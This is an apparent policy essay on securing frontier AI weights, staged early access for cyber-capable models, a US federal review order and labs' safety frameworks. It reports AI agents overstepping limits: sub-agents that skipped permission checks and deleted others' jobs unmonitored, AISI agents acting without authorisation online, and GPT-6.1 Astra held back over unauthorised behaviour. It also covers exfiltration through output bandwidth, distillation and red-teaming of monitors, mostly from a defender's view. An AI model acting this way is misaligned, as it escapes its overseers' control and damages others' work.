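The greatest difficulty with limiting output is that the service must also send data to customers. If a million people receive answers at once, at 50 tokens a second and four bytes a token, the service sends out 200 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could copy the whole model in under 90 minutes. The lab could instead limit each server separately. A server that answers 1,000 people needs 1.6 megabits a second, so a cap of 2 megabits a second wouldn't slow their answers, and a thief using that server alone would need 49 days. But a thief who controlled 100 such servers could send a different piece of the model through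 each and finish in about 12 hours. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

### What the labs say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail on how it protects its weights. In May 2025 it described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval, allowlisting and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. It hoped eventually to set those limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would have trouble copying a model before staff noticed. The controls are part of its ASL-3 standard (the third of its AI Safety Levels), which is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers.

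By Anthropic's own description, its protection still seems to be somewhere near SL3. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls and leaves sophisticated insiders and state attackers that chain together previously unknown flaws out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop such attackers. It also blacked out the caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. That makes sense as a way to keep weaknesses from attackers, but it means a reader can't tell how well the controls work.

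Anthropic is also testing stronger measures. In October it reported that it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and had run workloads there to measure the lost productivity, though it had not focused on physical security to the same standard. In May it had written that isolated networks looked unlikely to be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Another prototype checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. This might help detect weights being smuggled out in customer traffic, since stolen weights disguised as answers would presumably fail the check. The company aims to finish a strong majority of a longer list of improvements by July 2027, but says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

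OpenAI set new security requirements when it realised how capable its Astra model might be. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and extra monitoring. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the requirements, which suggests that it took them seriously. But the post gives no figures, such as how many people can reach the weights or how fast data can leave, and describes no outside test of the controls. On 1 September OpenAI named two ways such a model could cause severe cyber harm, through malicious users and through unauthorised actions by the model itself. It did not discuss a third way there, theft of the weights.

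Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used RAND's security levels to set how well the company should guard models with particular dangerous abilities. It adopted the aims of the levels but not RAND's lists of security measures, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the company has put in place.

There are few independent checks of any of this. The closest one that rud.is describes took place in February and March, when a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI use inside Anthropic. The attacks revealed several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise tested the monitoring of AI agents, not whether someone could steal a model.

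Gaps in monitoring also matter for theft. Rud.is recounts an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Copying weights would leave no such sign, because the originals stay in place.

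### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets an imitator copy part of a model's ability using only its answers, and it requires little data. According to rud.is, Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack, if they also produce a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript had 5,000 tokens, the set would be about 200 megabytes, or about 5,000 times smaller than the model in the example above. It would pass through the 10-megabit limit in under three minutes, and it would look like normal traffic because the service is meant to send answers to customers.

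A model's reasoning is the most valuable material for an imitator, so Anthropic hides some of it. Customers see a summary of the model's thinking, and a smaller model shortens passages of 50 to 500 tokens in the notes the model writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on transcripts from its real service. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. At the time of the report, the combined defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

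Distillation copies less of a model than theft does. The imitator needs a decent model to start with and the computing power to train it, and gets only the skills that the transcripts cover. But the resulting model has none of the original lab's filters. Labs can respond with account checks and limits on use, though Anthropic acknowledges that making a model harder to copy through its answers makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive. A lab should therefore strengthen its defences against distillation and theft together.

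Government reviewers need full reasoning traces to spot cheating and deliberate failure, but those traces would also help anyone trying to imitate the model. Any agreement on access should protect the transcripts as well as the model.

### Open models

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and the lab cannot withdraw access. If a lab plans to publish, securing the weights beforehand only controls when outsiders get them. Because the release can't be undone, this is an argument for reviewing open models more thoroughly than closed ones before release. However, the framework reportedly covered only closed models at first.

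Open models also affect how much it is worth spending to protect closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the frontier by about four months. If the same gap held for hacking ability, criminals who stole a model as soon as a lab finished training it would have about four months with a tool they would otherwise lack. If they stole it half a year later, they would gain very little beyond what they could already download.

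That estimate is for general ability, however, and the lag may be different for hacking. Rud.is considers the open model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5 but offers no test results. Another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models at hacking in July's joint government assessment. The lag could also grow if distillation gets harder, because some open models may owe part of their ability to it.

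Strict weight security can be worthwhile even if equivalent models will soon be free, because four months is long enough to repair a lot of software, provided that defenders have the model and attackers don't. Some people conclude that such security is pointless, but I think this would follow only if the lag were close to zero. Security matters most for the newest model, from late training until open models catch up, so a lab with a limited budget should concentrate on that period.

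### When the government has a copy

If officials take a model's weights away for testing, they create another copy, which they can avoid by testing through an account on the lab's servers. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate route to theft. If each site holding a copy had an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, using three sites instead of one would raise the chance of at least one theft from 2% to nearly 6%.

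Giving an agency a copy of the weights adds risk however well officials guard it, because the lab still has its own copy. The agency's building might be safer than the lab's. RAND's SL5 includes protection equal to what the government requires for its most closely held Top Secret material, and the NSA already works under such rules. But RAND names American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. An agency that held models from five labs would also be a more tempting target than any one of them.

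Testing on the lab's machines would let the lab keep control of its model weights, but the NSA would have to put its classified questions on a company's computers. As a compromise, the lab could place its own locked and encrypted hardware in a government building, or cleared officials could run the tests in an isolated room at the lab. Confidential computing might eventually let officials test a model without either side being able to read the other's secrets, but security gaps in current chips make it too risky to rely on for now.

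Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the three break-ins it disclosed in July to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator, which let models running without cyber safeguards reach the internet. The weights did not get out, but a poorly secured test site could expose them too. Anthropic now requires evaluators of such pre-release models to use hardened test environments without internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. OpenAI promised to give its outside testers recommended controls for risky work. A federal agency should meet terms at least as strict. It should also have to delete any copy when its access ends and prove it has done so, which the order's text doesn't expressly require.

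### What to require, and at what cost

Strong security slows research because staff wait for approvals, can't install tools freely and lose easy access to the models they study. Nobody has published a good estimate of the total slowdown, and RAND's experts disagreed most about these restrictions.

A rough calculation shows why a lab might hold back on security. If security made research 5% slower, the lab would lose about 18 days of progress a year. If a rival four months behind stole the newest model, the lab would lose a lead of about 120 days. Considering only its competitive position, the lab therefore gains from the extra security only if it prevents a theft that would otherwise have at least a 15% chance of happening each year. The threshold is much lower for the public, because the calculation leaves out the harm a criminal or hostile state might do with the model.

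That difference is the best argument for a requirement. A requirement would also bind competing labs equally, so none would fall behind by being careful. SL3, including its protection against insiders, looks like a reasonable minimum for any model that meets the order's threshold. The evidence doesn't support demanding SL5 now, since the chips and vetting it needs don't fully exist. Labs already near SL3 would need to make only modest changes, and those below it probably shouldn't be training such models.

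In practice a reviewer could ask for four things:

- The number of copies of the weights, where they are, and how many people can read them in full.
- The results of a test in which outsiders try to steal a dummy file as large as the model.
- A dated plan for SL4.
- Prompt notice if someone steals the weights, so that defenders know an unguarded copy exists. Anthropic already proposes to define such a theft as a "critical safety incident" in law.

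The reviewer would need to inspect the evidence at the lab and could leave most of it there, because a central file describing every lab's defences would be nearly as useful to a spy as the weights.

SL4 is harder to judge. A leading state would want a model that can break into well-protected systems, so SL3 is probably already too low for the most capable models. But SL4 requires new hardware and changes to how data centres work, and a lab that rushes may neglect ordinary weaknesses. In May Anthropic postponed its experiments with extreme security for four and a half months to work on its general list of improvements. RAND's advice supports that order, except for anything that takes years to build. A lab that wants a secure data centre in 2029 must settle the building's design and negotiate with chip makers well before then, whether or not any government has asked it to.

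## Who may use a model first

Securing the weights keeps a model away from people the lab hasn't chosen, but someone still has to decide who may use it and in what order. In a staged release, trusted partners get the model first and use that time to repair software, so attackers should find fewer flaws left when they get it.

Giving defenders a model first works only if they finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. The early users also have to keep the model and its findings out of attackers' hands, and someone has to pick the organisations whose repairs protect the most people.

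### Can defenders repair software in time?

First, the software's maker must write a patch. For serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, this took two weeks on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Then distributors must pass the patch on. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that developers fixed a dangerous flaw in the core of Linux in mid-October, but that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions, were still vulnerable on 31 October. Finally, users must install the patch. In an assessment by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45% of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

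At that pace, a flaw that a partner finds on the first day takes about four months to disappear from a slow operator's systems. Epoch AI estimates that open models also trail the frontier by about four months. Slow operators would therefore fix that flaw just as criminals could download a comparable model, and they would be late for any flaw the partners found after the first day. This estimate is rough because it combines an average, a single Linux flaw and a European survey, and many operators are much faster.

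Rival labs can catch up sooner than open models do. In May, about a month after Mythos Preview first finished AISI's simulated company network, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too. The security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws, calling the claim "just not true" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with other models when the early access began. For hacking as a whole, though, open models may lag by more than four months, since Kimi K3 beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark but trailed them at hacking.

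A patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. Help Net Security notes that attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes within minutes. An operator that takes three months to install patches can lose its head start on a flaw the day the patch comes out, even if the model is still restricted.

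Staged release helps most with software that its maker updates automatically, such as browsers and cloud services. It does much less for a utility whose custom control system can't go offline for repairs.

The number of patches is a further problem. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October batch, up from nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the normal load. Hackaday reports that Microsoft credits AI for the volume, and that only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered CISA's catalogue of actively exploited flaws so far that year. Administrators who can't install every patch at once need to know which few are urgent, and more early access to models would increase the number of patches without identifying those few.

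Partners had access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before its wider release. That was better than no head start, but it gave the average software maker only enough time to write a patch and left no time for anyone to install it.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Most of the first 50 or so partners build or maintain software that many others depend on. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was expanding the programme to roughly 200 organisations, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. The new partners came from more than 15 countries.

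By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. These are large gains, but Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired.

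Anthropic has published more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People then checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Few of the flaws that Anthropic reported had patches by 22 May:

| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | Reported | Patched | Share |
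|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |

The second row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Anthropic gives some fair reasons for the low numbers, mainly that maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

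Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of giving details. The company has a good reason to withhold descriptions of unfixed flaws, but that reason doesn't apply to totals, such as how many flaws each partner has fixed. Anthropic did publish a ledger of its disclosures in May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company then didn't update it until about September.

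OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, which Quartz (2026) describes as a similar consortium for the company's own cybersecurity model. Press accounts of Daybreak don't report how many flaws have been found or patched, so they can't show which programme does more good.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The White House (2026) launched GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, in mid-July, with CISA and the Department of War contributing. Open-source groups, infrastructure operators and technology companies take part voluntarily, but the launch statement does not list them. A senior official told reporters that the clearinghouse would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

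Outside reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by a Carnegie Mellon University institute. The clearinghouse is then meant to discard duplicates, confirm which flaws are real, and direct the worst ones towards repair. The White House said in July that this work had already begun but gave no numbers. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how researchers disclose flaws, urged the government to record a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

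Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports her other doubts. She said the institute lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to any hacker who broke into it. And the Treasury doesn't have the relationships with researchers and software makers that CISA built over the years. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, went further, saying the private sector was doing the job well without a new government body.

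Stamos may be right about finding flaws, since companies now find huge numbers of them. The case for a clearinghouse is stronger when it comes to deciding which repairs come first and telling the people who need them, and the experts supported that role more. CISA has since planned to move its own casework to a newer platform, VINCE-NT, and to require that platform for all reports to the agency after 17 November, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*. That could reduce the workload of the university's analysts if CISA has enough analysts of its own.

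### Keeping the head start from leaking

Each new partner adds people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the early-access period, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The real risk per partner is unknown. The lab can close a leaked account only after it learns of the leak, and Anthropic took about two weeks to learn of the one involving the contractors.

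The partners' findings can leak as well. Hackaday reports that in October someone revealed the php2shell flaw a day before its planned announcement, and a batch of Linux flaws went to a public mailing list by mistake. The rules on who may share such information have no legal force, so they depend on everyone who knows about a flaw keeping quiet, which gets harder as the group grows.

Labs can also check individual users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some safeguards if their work is legitimate, for example testing a client's defences. A fuller system would have tiers. Anyone could ask a model to explain a flaw or correct their own code. A user who had proved their identity and employer could use it to search for unknown flaws, and only a vetted team could have it build working attacks. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is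 already a rough version of this.

Identity checks make it easier to ban someone and harder for them to return under a new name, but they can't establish what a person intends to do. Suppose 10,000 people apply for the middle tier and 50 of them are criminals. A check that stops 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants would admit 5 criminals and turn away about 500 honest people. A stricter check would admit fewer criminals but reject more honest people. Someone who steals a verified user's login also gets that user's permissions. A lab therefore has to keep monitoring users after admitting them, and the strongest tier should probably be open only to organisations that can do some of the monitoring themselves.

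### The government's part in choosing

The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the broad aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. It doesn't define "trusted partner" or specify who decides if a lab and the government disagree. The law firm on Mondaq advises companies to approach the agencies early to "position themselves" for selection. That is sensible advice for a client, but a large bank can follow it much more easily than a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source code.

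In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 shortly before its planned launch, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI announced that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a wide launch. David Sacks, who had defended the June order, warned that restricting access to the best American models departed from the strategy Trump had set a year earlier.

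OpenAI's statement does not specify whether officials picked the partners, vetted OpenAI's list, or only received it. The messages in which the government cleared trusted partners suggest that officials did more than receive a list. The first message is from 25 June, about when the GPT-5.6 preview began, so it may well concern that model.

CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter, while Quartz mentions only one. By this account, labs would need the administration's agreement before bringing partners into a launch, and GOLD EAGLE would decide. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases, that dealings with the labs are voluntary and that decisions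 on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The CNBC account looks partly right. Besides the GPT-5.6 case, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organisations after the June suspension. But GOLD EAGLE's official task is to handle software flaws, and neither the order nor the launch statement gives it a say over access to models. CNBC's sources may have confused it with the review framework, or officials may have discussed a second role for it. The White House reply is also narrower than it sounds, because officials could clear partners for early access without formally approving a release. (Whether a lab can really refuse such a request is a separate question.)

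### Allies and the British testers

Allied countries have had less certain early access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, even while Glasswing continued to expand abroad. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such models can help defenders around the world. Americans would benefit too, because a flaw that a German company fixes in widely used software is also fixed on American computers once they install the update.

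In September the restrictions were extended to government testers. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until after a US review. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The stated reason was to ensure that US systems were secure before the labs shared the models with partners. Reuters, which summarised the report, got no immediate comment from the White House or either company.

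Reuters doesn't name the models, but Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the obvious candidates at the time. The request can at most have delayed AISI's access to Astra, since AISI published a test of it that same month and tested its successor by December. Reuters gives no dates that show whether AISI had to wait for Mythos 5.1.

The request fits the order, which puts the US government ahead of all "other trusted partners". The stated reason makes sense for foreign companies, which might otherwise learn of flaws in American systems before the Americans did. It is weaker for AISI, which tests models to find out how dangerous they are. AISI poses some risk, as its agents' unauthorised actions on the live internet in July showed. But it has some of the best cyber tests anywhere, while the American centre is short of staff. If each government took 30 days, testing one after the other would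 take 60 days instead of the 30 needed to test together. Alternatively, the British tests could be shortened, which would leave the lab less chance to act on what AISI found.

### Favouritism, and what officials know

An organisation with early access gets safer systems and can tell customers it is safer than its competitors. Something similar happened in 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The internet company Akamai recalls that a handful of firms got early notice and advertised that they were already safe, while the makers of Linux versions were caught unprepared. Officials who control early access could use it to reward friends, and even honest officials would tend to pick companies they already know.

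On the day Trump signed the executive order, The Register ran the headline *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan (2026) that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the reviews so that the public can see and question them.

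Labs may feel pressure too. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) traces Anthropic's troubles partly to its refusal to court the administration as other technology firms have. There is no proof that politics decided any particular case. OpenAI had to restrict GPT-5.6 within weeks of the action against Anthropic, so hostility to one company can't be the whole explanation. But without published rules, a lab that suspects unfair treatment has no standard for judging how it was treated.

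The government knows things that a lab doesn't. Its agencies track which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. A lab knows its customers, but it may never have heard of a small firm whose software runs the pumps at hundreds of waterworks. The NSA might know that a foreign unit has been studying that software. A list of first users chosen on purely commercial grounds would probably leave the firm out.

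This is a strong argument for letting officials nominate partners and warn a lab about unsuitable ones. It doesn't justify a secret veto, because most of what makes a good partner has nothing to do with intelligence. The government could publish criteria such as these:

- Reach. Many other organisations depend on the partner's software, or a failure of its service would endanger lives.
- Ability to repair. The partner has staff to fix what it finds and a record of doing so quickly, for example within 14 days for serious flaws.
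- Care. Only named people use the model, the partner keeps logs, and it reports any leak within a day.
- Nationality. Foreign organisations meet the same standards, and the government publishes any countries it excludes.

An applicant should get a decision, with reasons, within a fixed time, and a second official should review any refusal. If the reason is classified, the government could at least confirm that it rests on intelligence. After the model's general release, officials could publish how many partners each sector had, how many applicants they refused and how long repairs took. They wouldn't have to name the partners, since publishing the names might attract hackers.

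Under these criteria, Mozilla would qualify easily, but a rural hospital usually wouldn't, because it can't rewrite the software it buys. The order lets officials help such hospitals get covered models, but most hospitals would gain more if the companies that make their systems had early access and someone then helped the hospitals install the patches.

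## How a review would fit with the labs' own safety frameworks

By the time officials see a model, the lab has usually decided how dangerous the model is and what to do about it. It decides this under its safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards and security the lab promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

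A framework describes a capability level, a test for it, the safeguards required if a model reaches it, and who signs off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a rule for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Staff test each new model for this ability. If a model has it, Anthropic must filter relevant requests, vet the users it exempts from the filters, pay outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and guard the model's weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether the company goes ahead.

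### Three frameworks compared

The table compares three labs' frameworks with the June order.

| | Risks covered | Levels | Who decides | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Four thresholds, none for hacking | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Review of some risk reports, plus a roughly yearly check of procedure |
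| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | High and Critical for each risk | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misaligned AI | Critical capability levels, plus "tracked" levels in some areas | An internal governance body | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
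| June order | Hacking | One classified threshold | The NSA's director sets the threshold, but the lab decides on release | Government testers |

In all three companies, insiders make the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels and a stricter security standard but finds the section on governance thin. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company terms, the main governance rule is that an internal body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, credits OpenAI with covering misaligned models during internal deployment, but says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

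Anthropic's policy has the most detailed outside checks, but they can come late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before sending it to the board. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their objections may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes to complete future outside reviews before the board completes its own. The policy requires an outside review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the report.

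The trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the seven co-founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders backed them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to get their way in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests. Such a dispute has become easier to imagine since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, because a delay can now lower the share price.

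### Where the review and the frameworks overlap

The federal review covers only hacking, the one major danger for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold. Anthropic does test for hacking, and it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of that danger. But an official could not learn from the policy's four thresholds what Anthropic has promised to do about the next such model. The official could at least compare OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's level for hacking with the NSA's.

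All three frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons but the order doesn't, so each lab alone decides how to handle those dangers. NIST's testing centre could fill this gap without a new order, since its mandate already includes both kinds of weapon.

AI research done by AI is harder to fit into a review of a single model. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The policy illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing and algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). No test of a finished model can measure that speedup, so an assessor would need the lab's records over many months and would have to estimate how fast the work would have gone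 without AI.

### What a reviewer could have added to the Astra decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. So when OpenAI warned on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking, it paused internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements.

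OpenAI alone decided when the paused work could restart. A federal reviewer could have inspected the machines and confirmed that the isolated test environments and encrypted weights existed and worked, but the order gave officials no such role. It did let OpenAI ask at that point whether Astra would count as a covered model.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI and Irregular disagreed about how the model performed against hardened targets, so another assessment would have been valuable. The NSA could have run its classified tests and told OpenAI in confidence how the model performed against systems that private testers can't imitate.

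Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A reviewer could have spent the last weeks before release trying to get past those refusals and checked who was in the testing group. Sam Altman says OpenAI submitted Astra for federal review, so officials may have done some of this.

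The release came 27 days after the August warning but only two days after the formal declaration. A review that began only after the lab had reached its conclusion would have had almost no time, whereas one that began when the lab first had suspicions could have used nearly the full 30 days.

By contrast, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

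The difference makes sense because a lab can limit customers' misuse of a model by filtering their requests and restricting who gets the strongest features. Those measures help much less if the model itself goes beyond what an honest customer asked for. OpenAI could therefore release a model at its highest danger level for hacking and hold back the next model.

The June order would have helped little in the second case. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have counted as a covered model, as its predecessor presumably did, but the order sets no standard for a model that exceeds its instructions. The lab's own tests found the problem, which the federal review, going by its public text, wasn't designed to look for.

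A reviewer could still have made the decision more durable by recording which tests the shelved model failed and how badly. By 1 December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. With that record, officials could have run the same tests on the successor and asked OpenAI to explain any change in the standard.

### How firmly a framework binds a lab

A lab writes its own framework and can rewrite it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this had meant since the first version that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause.

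Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one lab paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other labs from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company doesn't promise to follow its industry recommendations if other labs don't.

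Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all competitors with such models, or close to having them, have strong protections and its own are worse. The first case seems unlikely while leading American labs are only months apart, and the second requires strong evidence about what rivals do in private.

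The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one lab does little for the public if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But it is weaker for measures that protect people whatever rivals do, such as guarding a lab's own weights. Anthropic was also under pressure from its own thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The timing doesn't prove that this difficulty led to the rewrite.

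The other labs have kept similar flexibility. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures achieve their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

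Smaller edits can matter too. In May 2025, the month its ASL-3 security standard took effect, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from many people getting round the filters, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but an outside reviewer would have wanted to hear the argument before the change.

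Since September, Anthropic has been stricter than its policy requires. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. Dario Amodei, who announced this on 30 November, said that no incident had prompted it. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Anthropic took these measures even though it had dropped its promise to pause, but it can end them whenever it likes, and investors now have a stake in when it does.

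### Three ways to combine the two

The first option is for the government to check that a lab followed its own rules. This would require the least work from officials, who wouldn't have to invent a standard, and each lab's rules already fit its own systems. Such checks can find failings. In 2024, Anthropic's review of its own compliance found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The second failing could have made a model look safer than it was, and an outside reviewer would have had more reason than Anthropic to look for other failings.

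A lab can change its safety framework before a review. In January 2026, a reviewer could have asked Anthropic whether it had adequate safeguards and, if not, why it was still training. In March, the same reviewer would mostly have asked whether the company had published the right reports. Anthropic could have passed both checks with identical safeguards. It issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July, so a model that took five months to develop could have started under one version and finished under another.

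The lab also interprets some of the rules. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI research, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports for *models* that have crossed the threshold, so on a literal reading the statement to investors may not trigger this rule. A summary table in the policy lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for this threshold, without that condition. The policy leaves such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

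A reviewer could deal with part of this by holding each model to the framework in force when its training began, unless a later version is stricter. That would stop a lab from relaxing a rule just as a model was about to break it. It wouldn't help with a lab that promised very little from the start, and it might encourage other labs to promise less.

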